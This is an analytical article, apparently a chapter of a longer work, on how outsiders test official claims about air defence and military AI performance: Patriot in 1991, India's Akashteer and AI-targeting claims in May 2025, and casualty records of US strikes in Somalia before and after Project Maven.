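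At the April hearing the Army presented a new assessment that dropped the spreadsheet and claimed success against 70 per cent of engaged Scuds in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. Out of 44 engagements, that comes to about 26 successes, of which 22 were destroyed warheads. The Army said it had high confidence in about 11 of the 22. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service, who had also seen the classified data, testified that the Army's original evidence supported only "one warhead kill", as Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reported.

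GAO then examined the 11 high-confidence cases. The published summary of its September 1992 audit, *Operation Desert Storm*, reports strong evidence of a kill in about 9 per cent of engagements, or four Scuds. This evidence included Scud wreckage with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data that showed a Scud slowing sharply amid debris after an intercept. In another 16 per cent of engagements, the evidence was weaker, such as tracking data that showed the interceptor near the Scud.

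The 9 per cent is the share of engagements in which good evidence of success survived, though people have often quoted it as Patriot's success rate. Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving any proof. According to the audit's subtitle, the data to settle the question does not exist.

### Measuring misses on a television screen

News crews in Riyadh, Dhahran and Tel Aviv had filmed many of the engagements, often from their hotels. Lewis and Postol collected the tapes, unedited where they could get them, for *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993). They analysed 33 attempts by individual interceptors to hit a Scud, about 38 per cent of all the attempts in the war.

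Hand-held news cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames, so the footage can't show whether an interceptor burst 5 or 50 metres from the warhead. Lewis and Postol therefore asked only whether the burst was too far away to have done any damage.

Air resistance stops the hot gas from an exploding interceptor within a few milliseconds, so the fireball stays almost still and gives the analyst a fixed point in shaky footage. Lewis and Postol paused the tape and measured, with a ruler on the screen, how far the Scud moved between frames. This distance, the "jump", was their unit. They then measured the gap between the Scud and the centre of the fireball in the first frame that showed the fireball. The interceptor had burst at some unknown moment since the previous frame, and in that time the Scud could have moved by one jump at most. So if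 the gap on the screen is *N* jumps:

distance at the moment of the burst ≥ (*N* − 1) × apparent length of one jump

This still holds when the picture is flat, because a flat picture can make two objects look closer together than they are but not farther apart. If a camera looks up at an angle of only 10 degrees to the Scud's path, a jump of 70 metres looks like 12 metres. If the gap is nine jumps, the interceptor burst at least 97 metres from the Scud, roughly ten times too far away.

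Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss if the gap was at least about three jumps. They found 25 clear misses, with an average gap of about ten jumps. In the other eight attempts the fireball covered the Scud, which proves little, since the fireballs looked about 100 metres wide on screen. In each of these eight, they saw either something come out of the fireball or an explosion on the ground, and concluded that the interceptor had not detonated the warhead.

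In an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January, the first interceptor burst nine jumps from the Scud, which then broke up. The second interceptor's fireball covered the warhead, but the warhead emerged and exploded on the ground 11 seconds later. It fell on wasteland and did no reported damage, and the Army apparently scored the engagement as a success.

The night before, Patriot had almost certainly hit a Scud over Riyadh. The missile came out of the fireball much brighter, flared and vanished. Three cameras recorded a flash from the ground 4.23 seconds after the burst, about when an intact warhead would have landed. An analyst who stopped the tape before the flash would probably have counted a kill. Lewis and Postol think the pellets hit the missile's body behind the warhead. A second Scud arrived moments later and demolished a six-storey Interior Ministry building, killing one person. An interceptor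 chasing it exploded in the air 1.1 seconds after the impact.

Postol had presented early results, 25 misses and one hit, at the April 1992 hearing and calculated how unlikely they were if the Army was right. If batteries fired three interceptors at each Scud and stopped 80 per cent of the Scuds, and if each interceptor had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.8 and *p* is about 0.42. The odds against that result would be more than 60,000 to 1. For a 40 per cent success rate, they would be only about 17 to 1. These odds assume that the filmed attempts were a random sample, but the cameras recorded only what was visible from a few hotels on clear nights.

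Sullivan and colleagues compared the Army's scores with Lewis and Postol's in a way that did not need a random sample. By then Lewis and Postol had scored 29 engagements, counting 28 failures and one Scud that might have landed outside the defended area. The Army's 59 per cent success rate implied only 18 failures in the whole war. The two sets of scores could not both be right, even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement that nobody filmed.

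### Nine objections

The Army and Raytheon said the films could not show whether Patriot had hit or missed. A team at the Army's White Sands Missile Range had reached the same conclusion, but it had worked almost entirely from edited newscasts, and Sullivan and colleagues call its report "cursory at best". GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) also sided with critics of the video analysis. It noted that test ranges film Patriot at 120 to 250 frames a second, that one camera cannot measure depth, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. But GAO was reporting the opinions of experts it had interviewed and did no technical review of the tapes.

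Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had testified against the video method, was one of the few critics to attempt measurements. He used the fireball for scale, assuming it was about 9 metres wide, which made misses of hundreds of metres look like near misses. At a meeting the physicists' panel held in May 1993, he accepted that the fireballs on the tapes were much larger and withdrew the analysis.

The panel went through nine objections.

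| Objection | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|
| News footage is not scientific data | Wrong: crude data is usable if the analyst respects its limits |
| After a successful intercept, the fireball will nearly always appear behind the Scud | True, but the method allows for a full frame of movement |
| The frame rate is too slow to measure a miss of a few metres | True, but the measured misses were far larger |
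| A flat image cannot give the true distance | True, but it can give a minimum |
| If the Scud flies towards the camera, its jumps look short and a kill may pass for a miss | Wrong: the fireball would cover the Scud for several frames, so it would not count as a clear miss |
| A warhead would not glow brightly enough to film | Partly right: air friction cannot explain the light, but something visible fell fast to the ground on almost every tape |
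| The bright object was not the warhead | Unlikely: it fell in about 10 seconds, as a warhead would, while a fuel tank would take 25 to 50 |
| Flashes on the ground do not prove that warheads exploded | Explosion is the only explanation that fits all the public data |
| Batteries fired about three interceptors per Scud, so most would miss anyway | True, but the scores for whole engagements still contradict the Army's |

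The panel did not measure the tapes itself, so it endorsed the method but not each number. It also worked without classified material and never saw how the Army had scored individual Scuds. One member, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, supported the overall conclusions but doubted that the bright object was always the warhead.

The panel drew three lessons from the affair. The office that buys a weapon and the company that makes it have too much at stake to be the only judges of its performance. Technical staff whose main job is to collect data should accompany new systems to war, since operators in combat have no time to do it. And the military should treat a complex system's first use in combat as part of its testing, because test ranges cannot reproduce wartime conditions.

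### Raytheon's reply

In *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War"*, Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) agreed with these lessons but little else. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, and Zimmerman was by then at the State Department. They argued that Lewis and Postol counted a Scud as stopped only if it more or less disintegrated, a standard Patriot could hardly ever meet.

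They sorted the 29 engagements by the best evidence that Patriot had failed in each. In eight, the Scud had done extensive damage, and they accepted those as failures. The case for failure rested on clear misses alone in four engagements, on flashes on the ground in 12, and on other evidence in five, such as a light that came out of the fireball on an unchanged course. They considered the evidence in the last two groups, 17 engagements in all, ambiguous or without a sound scientific basis.

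Damage and clear misses together give 12 failures, which is consistent with the Army's total of 18. The evidence contradicts that total only if the flashes are also counted as failures, which raises the number above 20.

Stein and colleagues say that a heavy object can make a flash just by hitting the ground. By the panel's own figures, an intact Al-Hussein would land with more than twice the energy of the explosive in its warhead, and films of a high-speed anti-tank missile with no explosive show similar flashes. They also say the panel misunderstood the word "dud". The panel had reasoned that since the Army reported only a few duds, nearly all the other warheads that landed must have exploded. Stein and colleagues write that the Army used the word only for warheads it had recovered largely intact, and that other warheads had left craters too small for an explosion.

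The point about duds weakens the panel's reasoning considerably. The impact theory is less convincing, because it works best for missiles that came down whole. A warhead that had broken off would land with only about a fifteenth of the energy of its explosive. There is also direct evidence from 19 February, when a warhead fell on Tel Aviv without exploding and none of the three films of that engagement shows a flash. This is what one would expect if the flashes came from explosions, though it is a single case and the cameras may have lost the warhead just before it landed.

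Their other main argument concerns the clear misses. In their example, a Scud has slowed to 1 kilometre per second, the camera is only 7 degrees off its path and the interceptor crosses at an angle. The interceptor passes within 10 metres and destroys the Scud, but the gap on screen is 3.8 jumps, which counts as a clear miss. This is consistent with the formula, because each jump would look only 4 metres long and the gap would give a minimum distance of just 11 metres. A threshold of three jumps is therefore too low for some camera angles. But at the same angle and speed, a gap of ten jumps, which was about the average, gives a distance of at least 37 metres, and it is hard to see how Patriot could have destroyed a warhead from that far away.

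They add that for two of the four Scuds with only clear misses, the Army had recovered debris with Patriot fragment holes or Patriot parts in it. If so, either the films or the matching of debris to engagements must be wrong in those two cases. Outsiders could not tell which, because the Army's score for each Scud was still classified.

Judging by the public evidence, Patriot probably stopped a far smaller share of Scuds than the Army's figure of 59 per cent. The films can't establish the actual share, and they don't show that it was zero. Israeli officials who had their own data also put the number very low. Moshe Arens, defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

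### The missile that Patriot did not track

Nobody disputes the worst failure. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery that was supposed to protect the area never fired. (The Army includes this Scud among the 44 and scores it as a failure.)

The cause was a small error in timekeeping. After the radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later and looked only in that region, the "range gate". If it found the object there, it confirmed the Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. The computer had to convert this count to a fractional number, and its 24-bit registers cut off the last digits. The resulting error grew for as long as the computer stayed on, by about one second every 12 days.

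| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had been running for about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the area its radar searched. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place, so a short test would probably not have exposed the fault.

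On 11 February, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. The shift grew steadily and the system lost its target at 50 per cent, so officials could have calculated the limit of 20 hours. GAO found that they did not, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They did correct the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

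This was a failure of completeness, in the previous section's terms, because a real object was missing from the picture. The screen could not have revealed the failure, and the public learned of it only because the Scud hit a building full of people. Only auditors who could read the program code and repeat the Army's calculations were able to explain it.

### Open footage and closed files

The Patriot claims were unusually easy to check. The Scuds came down near cities full of journalists, and at night, when explosions show up well on film. Broadcasters owned the tapes, so Lewis and Postol did not need the Army's permission to study them, and anyone who doubted their results could measure the same frames. But film could test only the kills logged in Patriot's records. The estimate that 45 per cent of interceptors were fired at debris or false targets came from a committee whose investigators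 had read classified Army reports.

GAO and the Congressional Research Service saw the Army's files and then published their criticisms in unclassified form, which is how outsiders know about the telephone spreadsheet and the engineer's late visits to craters. The open hearing in April 1992 also put pressure on the Army. After the committee's staff began to investigate, Army officials redid their assessment and publicly lowered their claims. Sullivan and colleagues could work entirely from unclassified sources because so much of the argument was public.

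Nobody has published a study that compares the two kinds of evidence for each Scud. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to conduct one if the government gave it access to the classified data. The Pentagon replied in May that another independent review would not add significantly to what it knew about Patriot's performance in the war.

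## Satellite images and wreckage: India's claims of May 2025

After India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, Indian officials claimed that an automated system had helped to stop every incoming attack. To check this claim, outsiders had mostly pictures of bases that looked undamaged, whereas Patriot's critics could measure its misses in films from 1991.

The conflict began on 7 May, 15 days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, in a campaign it calls Operation Sindoor, and Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft that night. Over the next three nights, Pakistan sent waves of drones, and eventually missiles, at Indian bases. India hit Pakistani air bases on 10 May, and a ceasefire followed that evening.

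### "Every inbound projectile"

Akashteer is the Indian Army's air defence control and reporting system. It combines data from several kinds of radar and gives control rooms, radar crews and gun crews the same picture of the air. It also exchanges data with the air force's equivalent, the Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), and with the navy's, Trigun. The Indian government wrote in the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer* that the system had "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May. Akashteer does not fire anything itself, so the claim must refer to interceptions by weapons it helped to direct. The government did not give the number of projectiles, define "neutralised" or explain how it knew.

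Other versions of the claim vary in strength and in the dates they cover. *BEL's Akashteer proves its mettle*, an early report in The Hitavada, credited the system with stopping "numerous" attacks. *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (Bhatt, 2025), published on 19 May, reported "100 per cent accuracy" for the whole period from 7 to 10 May and quoted a major who had supervised the system. Both the major and the government's release describe a system that didn't roar or flash but listened, calculated and struck, so the wording probably has a single origin and the major hardly counts as a second witness. News Arena India quoted a soldier who claimed a 100 per cent success rate for different equipment, the L-70 anti-aircraft gun.

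The claim about "every inbound projectile" cannot be literally true. Within three weeks of the ceasefire, the political scientist Christopher Clary reviewed the public evidence in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). He found that more than 50 people had died in firing along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Akashteer is not designed to stop artillery shells. Bhatt's version also includes the opening night, when missiles very probably brought down Indian aircraft over India.

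Even if the claim covers only drones and missiles aimed at bases on the last night, it goes further than Indian officials had gone that same morning, when they acknowledged "limited damage" from drone attacks at Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj. Wreckage from drones that gunners had already hit could have caused some of this damage, so the two statements don't flatly contradict each other, but the release doesn't mention any damage.

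### What the images could show

Clary found virtually no observable damage to Indian military facilities from anything Pakistan launched after the first night. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 air bases, but no photograph on social media and no commercial satellite image supported this. A New York Times analysis, as summarised by The Press, similarly found that images of the sites Pakistan claimed to have hit were "limited" and did not clearly show damage.

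In images of Pakistan, by contrast, the same newspaper found clear damage to facilities, though much less than India had claimed, according to NDTV. The Indian Air Force released pictures of nine of the 11 sites it said it had struck, and commercial images confirmed attacks at most of the air bases. The air force had a reason to release evidence. In 2019 India claimed to have largely destroyed a militant facility near Balakot, but an analysis in The Wire found no evidence of damage in a satellite image from the next morning.

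The same kind of evidence went against India in 2019 and in its favour in 2025, which is a good reason to take it seriously. It can rule out heavy damage more easily than light damage. At Udhampur, for example, Indian officials said that something was damaged. The New York Times found no visible damage in an image from 12 May, and Clary thought that one building might be damaged but called the picture ambiguous. The images that Clary reviewed show no clear damage at any of the four places on the officials' list. Satellite images can therefore refute Pakistan's claim to have destroyed Udhampur, but they can't show that nothing hit it.

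Clary therefore distinguishes between drones and missiles. The largest Pakistani drone that analysts identified from debris in India, the Turkish-made Yiha-III, carries a warhead at most a tenth the size of those on India's cruise missiles, so a hit from one could easily go unnoticed. Pakistan's Fatah missiles carry much larger warheads, and a hit on a base should have left visible damage. Clary concludes that many or all of the ballistic missiles Pakistan fired on 10 May "were intercepted or they missed".

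Image resolution sets a similar limit. The Week's *Operation Sindoor* (2025) describes a crater three metres wide at Pakistan's Murid air base, about 30 metres from a suspected underground facility. In a high-resolution commercial image with half-metre pixels, the crater would be six pixels wide. In the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose smallest pixels each cover 100 square metres, it would fill about 7 per cent of one pixel.

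The Murid images appeared more than two weeks after the strike. Late images can add evidence, as they did there, but can also miss damage that engineers have repaired. India cratered the runway at Sargodha on 10 May, and images from 11 May already showed repairs. In May 2025 Clary knew of no commercial image that confirmed India's claimed strikes on radars at Chunian and Pasrur. By early 2026, *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig 2026) could cite images that suggested damage at both.

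Even a clear image of damage may not show what effect the damage had. Jeffrey Lewis, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute, judged that India's strikes would not have disabled the Pakistani bases, while a later Swiss study called Sargodha inoperative. At Bholari, the images show only the roof of a hangar that India hit, not the inside. India believes the strike destroyed a radar aircraft there, while Pakistan says the aircraft suffered light damage and soon flew again.

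### What fell to the ground

Wreckage helps identify what each side used. The Washington Post found evidence of three crash sites in India and identified two of the aircraft as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan operates. This showed that India had lost aircraft, which its government would neither confirm nor deny at the time. The wreckage did not show what had hit them. Clary lists two Chinese-made missiles as possibilities, the air-to-air PL-15 and the ground-launched HQ-9, and does not rule out friendly fire.

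The last possibility is directly relevant to Akashteer, because the government also claims in its release that the system greatly reduces the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. This claim should be easier to check than an interception rate, since an aircraft that crashes in India leaves wreckage there. But only investigators with access to the wreckage and the firing records could determine whose missile brought it down, and the government has released neither.

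Debris also provides some evidence about the missiles Pakistan fired at bases. On the last night, something was intercepted near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border.

The Indian Army says it recovered debris from Fatah-I and Hatf-I missiles. Neither type could have flown that far, which supports Indian reports that India's defences had stopped a longer-range Fatah-II. Nine months later, Ladwig still called India's claims to have intercepted ballistic missiles unconfirmed. Counting debris would not help much because, as Clary notes, some of the "Pakistani" missile parts in earlier Indian reports look like pieces of India's own air defence missiles.

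### The Swiss study and its critics

The military historian Adrien Fontanellaz wrote one of the most detailed foreign accounts, which the Centre for Military History and Perspective Studies (CHPM), a Swiss institute, published in January 2026. ThePrint's *IAF achieved air superiority in Op Sindoor, forced Pakistan to seek ceasefire* quotes it at length. Fontanellaz's account explains how the shared air picture may have helped. India kept most of its radars switched off so that Pakistan could not locate them. Akashteer and the IACCS combined data from the few active radars with data from optical sensors, electronic listening posts and many civilian reports. Commanders could then wait until a target was well within range and switch on a missile battery's radar only briefly.

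This is the best public argument that the software mattered, and it is plausible. Pakistan tried for three nights to find the batteries, and no independent image shows that it destroyed one. But only people inside the Indian system could have seen the picture, so this part of the account presumably depends on what Indian officers chose to say.

Fontanellaz writes that Indian defences intercepted "most" incoming munitions, and does not repeat the official claim. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, a French summary, likewise has "the majority". Fontanellaz also warns against claims that rest on radar data. A target can vanish from a screen because a missile destroyed it, but also because the pilot dived behind a mountain or jammed the radar. The same caution applied to Patriot's "probable kill" symbol and would apply to any tally that India compiled from Akashteer's tracks.

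Pakistani critics object to the study as a whole. In *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, Bilal (2026), a research assistant at an Islamabad air power institute, points out that Fontanellaz declares that India won air superiority despite admitting that cross-checking the two sides' claims is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Bilal also complains that the study treats Indian claims as documented and Pakistani ones as exaggerated. For example, it cites PL-15 debris in India as evidence that Indian pilots evaded the missiles. Bilal has a point here, because although an unexploded missile is good evidence of a miss, a missile that hits its target also drops parts on the ground. Bilal adds that the study's translator had professional links to the Rafale programme and to Indian educational institutes.

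Bilal's objections weaken the verdict on air superiority more than the finding about India's defences. Bilal mentions Pakistan's claim to have hit a radar of an S-400, India's Russian-made long-range air defence system, but offers no image of it. *OP Sindoor Achieved Escalation Dominance, Says Swiss Report* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Fontanellaz found no independent image either. According to The Wire, Fontanellaz also acknowledges Indian failures and credits Pakistan with a decisive tactical victory on the first night.

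In May 2026 Fontanellaz and an Indian air force officer published a joint paper, Naik and Fontanellaz (2026), in *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* to mark the anniversary. Its publisher, an Indian air power institute, introduces the two essays as highlighting "a rising India", and Naik's essay calls for dedicated structures for "narrative creation". The paper makes it harder to cite Fontanellaz as a disinterested judge of what India's air force achieved, although it does not show that Fontanellaz was partial four months earlier.

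The agreement between the four outside accounts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Ladwig takes the sizes of the drone waves from Fontanellaz, the evidence of damage largely from Clary, and the account of the guns and jammers from Peri's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025).

### Why nobody can divide up the credit

The images support the conclusion that Pakistan's attacks did little damage to Indian bases and that India's defences probably deserve much of the credit, but they don't show the interception rate.

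Even the number of attacks is uncertain. Layton (2025), in a paper for the Australian air force, cites India's assessment that it engaged about 600 drones during the conflict. Fontanellaz counts more than 300 in the first wave, about 600 in the second and a larger third wave. If "larger" refers to drones, the total exceeds 1,500, and India engaged fewer than half of them. The two counts may cover different things, since "engaged" might exclude drones that India only jammed.

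Peri writes that Pakistan launched mostly small drones, intended mainly to saturate and map India's defences. An unarmed drone that found a radar and reported its position would have succeeded without causing any damage that a satellite image could show.

Suppose that Pakistan sent 600 drones, 100 of them carrying explosives. If the defenders stopped 98 of the 100, two would hit a base. If they stopped only 50, and 48 of the others crashed or missed, two would still hit. Satellite images of the base would look the same in both cases, so they could not show what share of the armed drones the defenders stopped.

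Dividing the credit among the defences is harder still. Fontanellaz attributes more than half of the destroyed drones to anti-aircraft guns and gives jamming a major role. Peri notes that the army had kept many of the guns only because their replacements were late, and had fitted them with new sights and ammunition. To isolate Akashteer's contribution, an examiner would need to know how well the same crews would have done with only radios and their own radars. Results from any units not yet connected to it in May 2025 would be a useful comparison, but India has not released any.

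The air picture may also have had gaps. Ladwig writes that low-flying drones exploited holes in coverage along the border in Jammu and Kashmir. Akashteer's records would not list a drone that the system never displayed, so a claim about "every" projectile can easily leave out such drones.

### Hits that Israel did not announce

Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 offers a comparison for how much damage a government can conceal. In July 2025 Nuki, Butcher and Madadi reported in The Telegraph that six Iranian missiles appeared to have hit five Israeli military sites during the war, including a major air base. Israel had not disclosed these hits, and its censorship laws prevented journalists in the country from reporting them. Another 36 impacts were already public, so the new data raised the known total to 42.

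The evidence came from researchers at Oregon State University who use satellite radar to detect bomb damage. A radar satellite sends out pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A collapsed building reflects the pulses differently from an intact one, so analysts look for places where the echo has changed, though they can't see what caused the change. The Jerusalem Post said it had independently confirmed the hits, without explaining how, but also noted that absolute confirmation would require satellite photographs or reporting from the sites. The Israeli military declined to discuss interception rates or damage, and said only that the relevant units had kept functioning.

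Radar became more useful in the 2026 war, when the United States restricted commercial imagery of Iran. MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* describes a tool from the investigative group Bellingcat that compares new radar images with a pre-war baseline. It flags a pixel if the change exceeds 99 per cent of normal variation. On an air base of 10 square kilometres, with 100,000 pixels of 100 square metres each, the tool would flag about 1,000 even if nothing were damaged. Analysts therefore look for clusters of flagged pixels near known military sites.

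Ordinary photographs from Sentinel-2 revealed further damage in 2026. Dawn's *Satellite images reveal damage to Israeli bases during war with Iran* (2026) relays an Israeli report, approved by the military censor, of damage at the Ramat David and Nevatim air bases. In June, The Times of Israel's *Satellite images appear to indicate damage at IAF base* (2026) described what looked like a damaged hangar at Ramat David, where the military had reported no impact. Like Israel, the US disclosed little about the damage to its bases. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that Iran had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at US military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

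These cases make the lack of visible damage at India's bases somewhat less reassuring. Clary argued that any damage must have been small enough for the government to suppress, and Israel kept ballistic missile hits on five sites out of the news until after the war. A radar survey of the Indian bases would be a cheap further test, because the European archive is free and covers May 2025, but nobody seems to have published one. It would be more likely to detect damage from missiles than from drones, whose small warheads might not change the radar echo enough.

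### Ninety-four per cent of what?

Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who was in charge of the Indian Army's information systems during the conflict, made the other claim at a press briefing in Delhi on 6 October 2025. He said the army had combined about 23 applications into a common operational picture. They included ECAS, an electronic intelligence tool, and Trinetra, which the army had linked to Project Sanjay, its battlefield surveillance system. AI models drew on 26 years of records of Pakistani radio and radar emissions, and on live data from drones, radars and satellites.

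The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* and Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) all report the accuracy claim, but they differ on what the 94 per cent figure measures.

| Report | What was accurate | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| The Tribune, paraphrase | Locating equipment and "enabling targeting" | More than 94% |
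| The Tribune and ThePrint, quotation | Where a gun or missile unit "would be located on the border" | 94% |
| ThePrint, summary | "Pinpoint targeting" | 94% |
| Rediff, quotation | Tracking sensors, their signatures, their movements and their units | Over 90% |

Sahni may have given several figures, or reporters may have condensed one. Reporters also disagree about a simpler number from the same briefing. ThePrint reported that the army's weather application forecast 48 hours ahead, while Rediff reported 72.

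None of the reports gives the number of cases, the permitted error in position, or the method of checking. A prediction that is two kilometres out might satisfy a planner but would be useless to a gun crew. The choice of cases also matters, because a model built on emissions has the most data when equipment is transmitting. Fontanellaz writes that several Pakistani radars went silent during the conflict to avoid attack. If Sahni's figure covers only equipment that was transmitting, it leaves out the targets that are hardest to locate.

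Sahni also did not compare the models with anything simpler. If 90 of 100 Pakistani guns had stayed at positions India had known about for years, an old list would have been 90 per cent accurate without AI, and a model that scored 94 per cent would have found only four more guns.

It is also unclear which version of the software achieved the figure. The Tribune reports that the army modified its electronic intelligence application during the operation, so a figure from an earlier test might not apply to the version that staff used. If the figure comes from wartime strikes instead, the same set of software may have helped both to choose the targets and to assess the results, since ThePrint reports that the 23 applications also supported damage assessment after strikes.

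The satellite images don't help to verify any of this. They mostly show runways and hangars, which India could have found on a map. Sahni was talking about guns and missile units near the border, and no one has published a list of those that India predicted, attacked or missed. The radars at Chunian and Pasrur are the most similar to the targets he described, but India attacked Pakistani radars with Harpy and Harop drones, which can find a transmitting radar themselves. A hit therefore doesn't show that the operational picture had the radar's position right. Even if the two radars were a random sample of the predictions made by Sahni's models, two correct predictions out of two would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the accuracy was above 22 per cent.

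India has the predictions and Pakistan knows where its guns were, but neither has a reason to share that information with the other. If India released the dates and coordinates of a random sample of old predictions, including the wrong ones, analysts could search commercial satellite archives for images from the same days and check some of the predictions. A gun under camouflage might still not be visible in the images.

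## Strike and casualty records: did targeting AI reduce civilian harm?

Satellite images can show that a strike destroyed a house, but not who was inside. To learn that, outside observers rely on casualty recorders, organisations that collect reports of deaths one incident at a time. Supporters of targeting AI say it spares civilians, and casualty records are the most direct public way to test this. In November 2026 the British recorder Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, published a study of US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. Recorded civilian deaths tripled after Maven's arrival. Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes, and the rest could be due to chance.

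### How a casualty recorder builds a case

Airwars' researchers search local-language news and social media every day for claims that a strike has harmed civilians. Airwars' *Methodology* lists sources ranging from news agencies to residents' Facebook pages, YouTube videos and militants' propaganda, which the researchers label as such. They archive what they find, record victims' names and photographs where they can, and check whether any force reported a strike nearby on that date. They also try to locate the strike, and call a location exact only if they can match pictures of the damage to a satellite image. A report that names a school isn't enough, because the bomb may have landed next to it.

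Sources often disagree about how many people died and which of them were civilians. According to Every Casualty Counts' *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status*, some recorders publish a range, some follow the majority of sources, and some trust certain kinds of source more than others. Airwars publishes ranges and adds up their low ends to get its minimum for a whole conflict.

The researchers also grade each incident. The table gives the totals for incidents since 2007, taken from a 2025 archive of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

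| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The US accepted responsibility, or at least two credible sources reported harm and US forces probably struck nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | Only one source | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

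The US military had accepted five deaths.

Airwars' totals probably miss many deaths, because its archive includes only deaths that someone reported. Much of Somalia is also hard to investigate. Amnesty International could cover only a small part of the country for its 2019 report on US strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*.

But a minimum count can also be too high if the recorder attributes strikes to the wrong force. *Appendix A* (2023), a supplement to a law article on the Somalia strikes, counts 329 likely US strikes in Airwars' data, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. The other 84 could be undeclared US military strikes, CIA strikes or strikes by another country. A critique on Hiiraan Online objects that Airwars attributed some strikes to the United States based on general references to "international partners". In August 2024 Airwars added a separate category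 for unknown foreign forces.

Strikes have since become harder to attribute. Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026) relays a Guardian investigation of undeclared Emirati strikes from an air base that the Emirates share with US forces. On 10 November 2026 one strike killed two men who, a relative said, were collecting frankincense. Africa Command denied carrying it out, and weapons analysts matched a tail fin to a type of Chinese-made bomb that the Emirates have reportedly bought.

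When the US military accepts an incident, its figures tend to be close to Airwars'. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) reports that the Pentagon counted 80 dead in an attack on a Yemeni port in April 2025, while Airwars counted at least 84. For a strike on a house in Sanaa, the Pentagon accepted five deaths and Airwars had found three or four. They disagree more about which incidents to count, since the Pentagon accepted only three of at least 30 that Airwars documented in that campaign.

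Africa Command accepts an incident only if the evidence makes US responsibility more likely than not. UA.News reports in *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* that the command applied this standard when it declined to link its November 2025 strikes near the Somali town to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians. The command did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

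### Sixty-four strikes and 153

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. The Airwars version of the study, *Maven's dawn* (2026), takes the date from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, which reports that the software reached US special forces at Baledogle air base that month. The table gives the study's figures, taken from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and adds deaths per strike.

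| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, then, about 35 came from the greater number of strikes and about 19 from the higher rate per strike. A single strike that killed 20 people could account for the whole rise in that rate.

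The share of strikes that harmed anyone is a steadier measure, because one disaster counts only once. The rounded shares correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. A standard test divides the gap between the two shares by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of strikes, and *p* is the share for both periods together, 40 out of 217. The gap is 6.2 percentage points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 5.8 points, and *z* is about 1.07. If the risk had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 28 per cent of the time. Other common tests give between 25 and 34 per cent, and researchers usually want less than 5 per cent.

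Rounding the shares makes little difference. With nine harmful strikes before Maven, there would have to be 41 afterwards, more than one in four, for the result to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test also treats strikes as independent, although several may come from one operation and share a mistake, so the real uncertainty is greater.

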